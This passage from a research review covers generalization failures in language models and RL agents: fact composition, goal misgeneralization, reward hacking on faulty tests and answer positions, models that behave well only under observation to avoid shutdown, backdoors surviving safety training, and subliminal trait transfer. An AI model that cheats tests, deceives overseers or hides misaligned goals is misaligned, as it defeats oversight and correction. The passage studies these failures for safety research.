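Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised this to only 8 percent for the group that included the people in those questions. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million parameters, also stayed at 1 percent for people outside that group. The model had the necessary facts and, apparently, enough capacity.

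The researchers then tried nine ways of adding examples to pre-training. They divided the people into an exposed group, which appeared in the added examples, and a held-out group, which appeared only in the ordinary biographies. Friends and enemies always came from the same group. Some examples were sentences and others were triples, a structured database format. Only some named the friend who connected the two facts. The table shows results for some of these methods, in percent. The exposed people in the test had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions.

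| Combined examples | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held out | Single facts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences naming the friend | 2 | 2 | 89 |
| Sentences without the name | 54 | 1 | 75 |
| Triples naming the friend | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| Triples without the name | 71 | 1 | 40 |
| Sentences and triples, with and without the name | 76 | 1 | 82 |

Examples that named the friend did not help on their own, presumably because the model could predict the birthday from the friend's name and had no facts to combine. Examples without the name helped a lot, but only for the people they were about. None of the nine methods raised two-hop accuracy for held-out people above chance. Repeating the experiment with a Llama-style model gave the same result.

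Even the 76 percent may not reflect much combining, because the pre-training text contained combined facts about these people and the model may have recalled some answers directly. Accuracy on three-hop questions about the same people stayed at 1 or 2 percent, which also suggests that the model had not learned a general method for combining facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that it learned associations specific to each person.

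The extra examples also reduced ordinary biographies to 30 percent of the mix. When the triples left out the friend's name, accuracy on single facts about held-out people fell to 40 percent.

### Where the model looks for the second fact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure to particular layers of a network. (This is a different team from the one that studied overshadowing.) They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, and 95 percent of the facts could also be used in combined examples. On new combinations, its accuracy eventually reached 100 percent when both facts came from that 95 percent. Later in training, accuracy also improved when only the second fact came from that group. It stayed near chance when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

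When the network answers a two-hop question, it has identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, and the layers above use that entity to find the answer. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. Training on a single fact therefore teaches the lower layers that fact but doesn't train the upper layers to use it. When the fact is needed as the second step, the computation has already passed the layers that could supply it.

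The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. First, they gave the upper layers extra training on the missing facts, using internal representations as input, and the model improved substantially on the combinations it had been failing. Second, they built a network that runs the same layers twice, so the second pass can use any fact the first pass can. This network correctly answered 97 percent of questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own in training, and 84 percent of questions where both facts had appeared only on their own. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79 and 66 percent.

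Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a model to combine separately learned facts without changing the network. In their symbolic data, a single-fact question is an entity followed by a relation, and a two-hop question is an entity followed by two relations. They added a second copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front. The placeholder shifts the entity to the position where the model normally works out the bridge entity, and the relation to the position of the second relation. The copies add no new facts or combinations. After long training, accuracy on combinations of facts that had appeared only singly rose from near zero to 100 percent.

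Removing parts of the new training data showed which of them mattered:

- When only the never-combined facts had the new format, the model could not combine them. The facts it had practised combining needed the same format too.
- When only some of the never-combined facts had the new format, accuracy improved only partly.
- Without any two-hop examples, the model did not learn to combine facts at all.

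This is consistent with the results of Karmim and colleagues, who concluded that a model has to see people in combined examples before it can answer two-hop questions about them. Their nine methods changed only the text about exposed people, while held-out people always appeared in the same kind of biography. Their experiment therefore shows that practice with some people does not carry over to others whose facts the model has seen only in the usual way. Venuto and Venuto, however, changed how the never-combined facts themselves appeared.

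Another difference is that Venuto and Venuto held out 5 percent of the facts, while Karmim and colleagues held out whole people. Each of Venuto and Venuto's 200 entities had 20 facts, and on average 19 of them were available for combined examples, so the model had plenty of practice with almost every entity. A model may need practice with a person, a suitable format for the facts, or both, and neither experiment shows which.

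The placeholder method is also hard to apply to ordinary text, which has no fixed position for the second fact. Even with symbols, training on a larger set of 2,000 entities and 200 relations did not produce full accuracy in the same number of steps. However, real documents often mention related facts close together. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this gives large models the exposure that the invented biographies lacked.

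### Correct answers without combining facts

A model can also pass a two-hop test without taking two steps. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) originally proposed the identity bridge for two-hop questions in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They trained models on single facts plus a statement of the form "b is b" for each bridge entity. With only one type of first relation, the models answered nearly all new two-hop questions, but they had formed a direct link from the subject to the final answer, for much the same reason that the reverse entry described above fills in. The link became less reliable as the number of relation types rose to nine. Venuto and Venuto tried a similar method with 20 relations and no two-hop examples, and accuracy was zero.

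Questions about real facts offer other shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because that phrase often appears near her name, or because it is a common answer. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

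*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in tests where a model applies several functions to a string of letters. Researchers usually count a sequence of functions as new if it did not appear in training, even though it may do the same thing as one that did. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as doing those steps in reverse order.

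For models trained only on final answers, accuracy depended mostly on this overlap. It was 4 percent when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70 percent when all of them did. When the functions were random lookup tables, so that no two sequences were equivalent, accuracy was zero. Models also trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length. Pruthi and colleagues argue that many positive results for models trained only on final answers may be artefacts of how researchers built the tests.

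They studied functions rather than recall of facts, so their result does not directly undermine the experiments above. The random facts that Venuto and Venuto used allow few equivalent combinations. One finding from the work on functions does carry over. Accuracy fell when functions appeared in positions that were rare for them in training, even for models that worked step by step.

### Frontier models

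Large models have become much better at combining familiar facts. Greenblatt asked them questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. The questions were meant to exclude shortcuts, and a model that always gave the most common answer would have scored below 5 percent.

| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
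| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that also included the numbers from 1 to 300. These numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they give the model more text to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 17 percent.

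In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao suggested that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. For one of his test questions, a model had to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

The trend is clearer than the exact scores. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected. Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, and its two-hop score rose to 52 percent on better-known facts. Google and Anthropic have since released successors to all these models.

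A model that can combine familiar facts may still fail to combine facts it has just learned. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This may be because the models saw the real facts in many contexts during pre-training, including some that prepared them to use those facts as a second step. Nobody outside Meta and OpenAI can check this, because the training data is not public.

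Reversals also remain difficult. In the test Calderon and colleagues used to separate stored facts from recalled ones, models did worse when a question reversed the order in which Wikipedia presents a fact. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. On multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce. Reasoning before answering especially helped on reverse questions, perhaps because a model can name several bands and recall where each one first played.

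## How correct rewards can produce the wrong goal

The failures so far have all been wrong answers, but an agent that acts in an environment can also keep its skills in a new situation and use them for the wrong purpose. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned points for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order and lost points for any other order. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully, losing more and more points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

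This is goal misgeneralization. The rewards were correct, because the agent earned points only for visiting the right sphere and never for following the bot. Shah and colleagues look for three things in an example:

- The model behaves well in training and badly in a new setting, with no further training in between.
- It visibly keeps its abilities in the new setting.
- Its behaviour there fits some other goal, meaning that it performs some non-trivial task almost as well as possible.

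They also require that the model be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting after a change of prompt or a little fine-tuning. When they turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was plain incompetence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish misgeneralization from reward hacking. An agent exploiting a flaw in its reward scores well by that reward, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores badly by it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the early definitions set no formal standard for how low the reward must be.

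### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this in modified video games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

They then put the coin in random places. The agent still reached the end of the level competently, and it generally ignored the coin. Reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right would all have earned full reward in training. To separate the last two, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time.

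Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. Their original agent had scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it had apparently been collecting misplaced coins only by accident.

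An agent can also create the new situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a monster that hits a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

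### The argument for capable systems

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that much more capable systems could fail in this way too, with far worse results. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Correct feedback in training fits more than one goal.
2. Inductive bias decides which of the fitting goals a model learns, and it need not favour the intended one.
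3. A capable model keeps its abilities in new situations, whether or not it has the intended goal.

To illustrate how the same data can fit more than one goal, Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The customer dislikes cost, night flights and, most of all, stops. The table scores the options for one past booking under these preferences (−1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop, −3 for a night flight) and under a mistaken version (+1, −5, +2).

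| Flight | True preferences | Mistaken preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both versions predict the customer's choice. But offered several non-stop flights, an assistant with the mistaken version would book an expensive one at night.

Which goal wins can depend on small initial advantages. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified model that mixes several fixed behaviours, where training changes only the probability wᵢ of each. These probabilities are proportional to e^ηᵢ, and gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

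wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the behaviour's average reward and r̄ is the average for the whole mix. Suppose an agent starts with a 50 percent chance of running right, a 30 percent chance of fetching the coin and a 20 percent chance of standing still. In the original CoinRun levels, the first two earn full reward and standing still earns nothing. By the time standing still has fallen to 1 percent, running right has risen to 78 percent and fetching the coin has fallen to 21 percent, although the rewards never favoured one over the other.

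Inductive bias is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, favouring colour over shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. The order of training also mattered, because agents trained on one object and then another often kept preferences from the first stage.

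Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts the reward. Improving the first model normally makes the agent more reliable, but if the reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Do these agents have goals?

Arguably, the CoinRun agent had no goal, only a habit of moving right, and the experiment gives this some support. One part of the agent chose its actions, while another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, yet the agent went through the wall. If it had been planning to reach the place with the highest estimate, it would have stopped there.

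Shah and colleagues' definition avoids the issue because it describes only behaviour and does not require the model to represent a goal internally. Brown and Young found that such behaviour can at least be consistent. They trained 108 agents to seek objects in mazes, then placed them in mazes with pairs of objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent. The scores predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

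That is good evidence of stable preferences, though a moth that always flies to the brighter lamp would pass the same test. The argument about capable systems requires more, because Ngo and colleagues mean models that choose actions by predicting whether they will lead to favoured outcomes. They leave open how much existing networks plan in this way, but expect such planning to become more common because it makes good use of limited data. The toy agents show that correct rewards can leave the wrong preference in place, but the case for dangerous planning depends on other evidence.

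### Would more varied training be enough?

The 2 percent result suggests that including some situations where the goals conflict is an easy remedy, though the share needed varies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training mazes. The share was similar for a game with keys and chests, but 1 percent was enough in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

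Their theorem explains why a few such cases may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. If the total reward for each maze ranges from 0 to 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of the mazes, then pursuing the wrong goal everywhere earns an average reward at most α below the best possible average. With conflicts in 1 percent of the mazes, for example, the loss is at most 0.01. If training accepts any behaviour within ε of the best possible average, it can accept pursuit of the wrong goal when α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

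Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better by training more often on mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable reward. Every version they tested worked at 1 percent in the corner task. But the method needs some way to find or create the conflicting cases, and correct rewards in those cases.

Sometimes very little information is missing. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on levels where the coins had been moved, but received no rewards there. The agent formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for, so a person could identify the right one by answering a single question.

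In ordinary use, designers may not know which situations would distinguish the intended goal from another that earns the same rewards. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. If she always met friends in restaurants, "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" would have earned the same rewards. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data, when she might prefer to meet another way. More varied training data removes the ambiguities that designers foresee, and perhaps some others by luck.

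### Tests in language models

Language models may have an advantage over agents that learn from scratch. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train on a great deal of text about what people want, so the intended goal may be the easiest one to learn. Ngo and colleagues give the hopeful example of InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French.

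They reply that a model can understand what developers want without adopting it as a goal, since training favours models that have low loss and fit the inductive bias. The sphere agent could observe its penalties and still followed the wrong bot, so having the information isn't enough, though a model that already has the right concept may still be more likely to learn the right goal.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) tested this with a language-model version of CoinRun. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. The models wrote out their reasoning, then chose an option, and were rewarded if it was correct. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A earned as much as solving the problems. Other copies of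 the models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

On 135 new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 67 percent after training with shuffled options and 26 percent after training where A was always right. In the second case, it chose A 99 percent of the time. Many models could still do the mathematics. The table shows how often, in percent, a model chose a wrong option even though its reasoning supported the right answer, as judged by another language model. The last column shows the results after 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

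| Model | Shuffled training | Always A | Always A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 21.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.0 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 |

A stricter check that compared only the final number in the reasoning gave lower figures, such as 19 percent instead of 66 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model.

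The shortcut also spread beyond mathematics. On one question that offered a harmful option and an honest one, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when it was labeled A and never when it was labeled B. After the extra training, in two of its three runs, the model still chose A on about 84 percent of a small set of general-knowledge questions.

The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, which is the best evidence here that greater ability helps. But Llama 3.1 was larger than some of those models, and its accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. All these models are small by current standards, and "choose A" is a very simple goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler goals in frontier models.

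It can be hard to tell whether a finished assistant was trained with correct rewards. InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, and Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to answer harmless questions informatively and did the same with harmful ones. However, OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice, in which case the feedback itself was incorrect.

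### Good behaviour only under observation

Shah and colleagues also imagine two highly capable models. One does what its designers intended. The other has a different goal but acts exactly like the first throughout training to avoid being shut down for misbehaving. Correct labels cannot separate the two if they cover only situations in which the second model behaves well.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about honesty. Suppose a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct. It could learn to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say, and the two differ only on code with flaws the engineer would miss. The paper proves that training may produce a model that predicts the engineer if the training process does not favor some models over others when all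 perform optimally on the training cases. If the labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally will reproduce the engineer's judgments. Correcting the labels therefore makes this failure avoidable but does not rule it out.

The theorem does not establish how likely the failure is, and the failure might be avoided in several ways. If a model cannot distinguish some labelled cases from unobserved use, it will misbehave in those cases too, and training on the correct labels will penalise it. Inductive bias may also favour the honest model, and developers may be able to examine a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

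Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model to show that correct rewards can make such behaviour worse. The model mixed two behaviours, each of which answered questions with one marking and refused those with another. Reinforcement learning on questions with one marking raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions with the other marking fell from 40 percent to zero. Ngo and colleagues cite a less artificial experiment, in which researchers trained large language models to behave well or badly depending on the date. The bad behaviour often survived later safety training. In both experiments the researchers themselves introduced the unwanted behaviour, so neither shows how often ordinary training would produce it.

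## How correct outputs can carry unwanted traits

Goal misgeneralization shows up only in new situations, but correct examples can also make a model behave worse on the kind of task it trained on. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short programming problems that each came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers, while a test expected the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so to pass it the model has to cheat by writing a special case for those inputs.

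### Honest code with suspicious reasoning

The researchers built their training set in three steps:

1. They had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) telling it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. With this prompt, it cheated 28 percent of the time.
2. They kept only honest solutions. They drew ten attempts at each problem, picked honest ones, and used another language model to filter out any remaining cheats. They also checked many of the final 146 examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that the filter had missed.
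3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating.

On new problems of the same kind, the model fine-tuned on honest solutions with the system prompt removed cheated significantly more often than the original model. A copy trained on honest solutions with the prompt left in cheated less than the original. The model trained without the prompt cheated nearly as much as one trained entirely on cheats with the prompt. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a model that sees cheating only alongside an instruction to cheat can learn to cheat only when instructed.

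The solutions were honest, but training also included the reasoning the model wrote before each one. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent. On the smallest-number problem, it considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote a correct function. Most passages looked less suspicious than this one. The researchers drew ten at random and considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

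The training loss shows how such reasoning can matter. For a problem x, reasoning r and final code a, the loss on one example is

−log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

The filter checked only a. Lowering the first term makes the model more likely to reason in the same way about other problems, and with the system prompt gone, it learns to do so without being told to. Lowering the second makes it more likely to write honest code after such reasoning. The two effects can pull in opposite directions, as these invented figures illustrate:

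| | Thinks about passing the tests | Cheats when it does | Cheats when it doesn't | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Model B before training | 60% | 40% | 2% | 24.8% |
| Either model after training | 50% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |

Training halves the cheating rate both when a model reasons about the tests and when it doesn't. Model A still cheats more overall because it now reasons about the tests five times as often, and cheating is more common when it does. Model B already reasoned about them often before training, so it cheats less overall.

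The researchers found a similar split when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. Every model still cheated more than a copy trained with the system prompt left in.

The natural next test is to train on the code alone. If cheating still rose, the code would have to carry the trait. Azarbal and colleagues agree that this test would be informative but have not reported running it. The existing experiment supports the claim that training reinforces reasoning as well as answers, at least when the training text includes that reasoning. Turner makes the stronger claim that rewarding an output strengthens the internal computations that produced it. This is harder to establish because training could make the same text more likely through a different computation.

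Other work suggests that models pick up the reasoning patterns in their training examples. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares copies of Qwen3-8B trained on reasoning written by either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 often breaks off to propose a new approach, while gpt-oss-120b tends to follow one line of thought. Each copy took on the pattern of the model it learned from.

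Azarbal and colleagues think their mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. But they worry that any training that makes a model think more about passing tests might increase cheating, however reliably the developer detects cheats. Changing the prompt between generation and training can also reduce cheating.

### Numbers that carry a preference for owls

Checking the reasoning as well as the answers in training data may not be enough to keep out unwanted traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). They told the teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded any output that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls, although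 its training data contained only numbers.

The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time.

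In a more worrying version, the teacher had learned to write insecure code and had become broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. It wrote out reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The student trained on these answers still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the traits in the data by reading many examples, asking language models to classify them, and putting examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably detected the traits. The data seems to contain statistical patterns from the teacher that affect only a closely related model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preferences to another copy of the same model but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass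 traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of an earlier model.

Azarbal and colleagues argue that the effect in their cheating experiment cannot be purely subliminal, because GPT-4o-mini's solutions also affected other models. That argument is weaker if those models are related to GPT-4o-mini, but the explicit discussion of passing tests in the data is a simpler explanation for the effect.

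### Why unrelated outputs can move a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. The inputs can be anything, but the two models must have started from the same parameters.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how correct outputs can carry an unwanted trait. Its score for a certain number is a, and its score for owls is a + b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at zero. Training the teacher to favour owls raises each parameter to 0.1, which raises its owl score to 0.2 and also its number score to 0.1. A student that copies only the number score raises a to 0.1, so its owl score rises to 0.1, half the teacher's. In an unrelated model, the same parameters may affect the scores differently. If the owl score there were b − a, copying the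 number score would lower the owl score to −0.1.

In general, let d be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J be the matrix of slopes that shows how each output changes with each parameter. The outputs of the two models then differ by about Jd. A gradient step of size α on half the squared difference moves the student's parameters by αJᵀJd. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take its product with d:

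α · dᵀJᵀJd = α‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, and it points towards the teacher whenever Jd is not zero.

In a demonstration on handwritten digits, a student learned to classify them far better than chance without training on any digit images or on the teacher's scores for the ten digits. But the theorem predicts only the direction in which the student moves, not how far it moves or whether that is far enough to show the trait. It also doesn't directly cover the main owl experiment, where the teacher and student had the same parameters and only the teacher's prompt was different.

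Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an account that does cover this case. A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, and a steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to them to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed such a vector by averaging the difference that a prompt like "You love cats" made to the activations. They found that:

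- Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a shift in their own activations that pointed in much the same direction. Students of a neutral teacher did not.
- Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the trait.
- When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.
- Four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that did not change the model's preferences at all, and students did not pick up a liking for them.

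A vector that makes a model like cats also slightly changes the numbers the model writes, so a student trained on those numbers can predict them better by acquiring the vector. If the student is a related model, the vector makes it like cats too. An unrelated model represents cats differently, so it learns nothing about them from the numbers.

Whether the student acquires the vector also depends on the optimizer. The student did not acquire it with plain gradient descent, because a few parameters with very large gradients outweighed a weak but consistent pull towards the vector. Adam rescales each parameter's step, which allowed the weak pull to take effect. This rescaling also helps models learn rare kinds of example. The trait passed to the student only when the researchers used low-rank training, which restricts how the parameters can change, and not when they fine-tuned the whole network.

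For lists of numbers, much of the fingerprint may be how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this on small Pythia models. The researchers took lists that the original model wrote before it was trained to have the trait, and replaced every number with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to start its own lists with. The new lists reflected the teacher only in how often it favoured each opening number. With the effect of neutral lists subtracted, they still transmitted between 40 and 92 percent as much of the trait as the teacher's own lists did.

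Ordinary sentences can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher model only paraphrased sentences that the researchers supplied. Faithful paraphrases passed on its preference for an animal, even when the sentences contradicted that preference.

The evidence is strongest for simple traits such as favourite animals. Cloud and colleagues regard this as a limitation, according to Nature Asia, and it is still unknown how more complex traits might spread this way.

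### Old names for birds

A set of examples can also carry a trait through an impression that any reader might form, rather than through an invisible fingerprint. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that asked for a species of bird. Every answer was a name used in the 19th century but not today. Afterwards, the model often behaved as though it were still the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states.

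Whether these answers count as correct is debatable. Each one names a real bird, and the question does not ask for the current name. But someone checking the data against a modern field guide would mark them all as out of date. Replacing them with modern names would presumably remove the 19th-century behaviour, so by that standard this is an ordinary data error.

Betley and colleagues trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. An Israeli dish is a good answer to a request for a dish, so there is no label to correct. The training set is unusual only because it contains nothing else. They also show that people could exploit this kind of generalization to corrupt a model with examples that each look harmless.

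They explain the bird result in terms of probability. Suppose a modern assistant gives an archaic name one time in a hundred, and a 19th-century speaker does so half the time. Each archaic answer then favours the 19th-century speaker by 50 to 1, and five in a row do so by more than 300 million to 1. After 208 archaic answers, the modern assistant is no longer a plausible source of the data.

But a speaker who belongs to the 19th century only when naming birds would explain the data equally well. Write H for the speaker who is always in the 19th century, H_b for the one who is there only for birds, and D for the training data. Then

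p(H | D) / p(H_b | D) = [p(D | H) / p(D | H_b)] · [p(H) / p(H_b)]

The first ratio on the right is 1 because both speakers give the same answers about birds, so the choice between them depends entirely on the second ratio, which represents the model's inductive bias. This is the same underdetermination as in the stars and moons example, except that the competing rules are kinds of speaker.

Betley and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model learns the general version. Its pre-training text includes many 19th-century writers but nobody who writes like one only when the subject is birds. The narrow version may also require a larger change to the parameters, as other researchers found for models trained on bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues did not test either idea on the bird names, and they do not have a general method for predicting how a new dataset will affect a model.

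### From economics to politics

Companies often fine-tune models on a small set of answers about their own field, which is a more ordinary use than training on bird names. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and they passed a moderation filter. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and had another language model score the political lean of each copy's answers on other subjects.

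The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. The model shifted less on everyday matters such as holidays and food, and almost not at all on neutral questions, such as those about jigsaw puzzles. Even the balanced set moved the model somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so a set its makers consider balanced may not be neutral for a particular model.

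The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28 percent of the time when asked open questions, such as what it thought of a particular group of people. The original model never did. The researchers also wrote two sets of 85 questions to probe for hard-right and hard-left views, and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
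|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Graham and colleagues argue that the models infer an ideological identity from the data and apply it elsewhere. The table only partly supports this. The right-leaning model also became more extreme on the hard-left questions, by about as much. Many of these questions push for an extreme answer, so some of the increase probably reflects weaker resistance to leading questions rather than a political identity.

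The shift was also smaller in other tests. Google's Gemma 3 shifted in the same directions, but less. GPT-4.1's score on a multiple-choice survey of political opinion moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data roughly halved the left-leaning shift and removed most of the right-leaning one.

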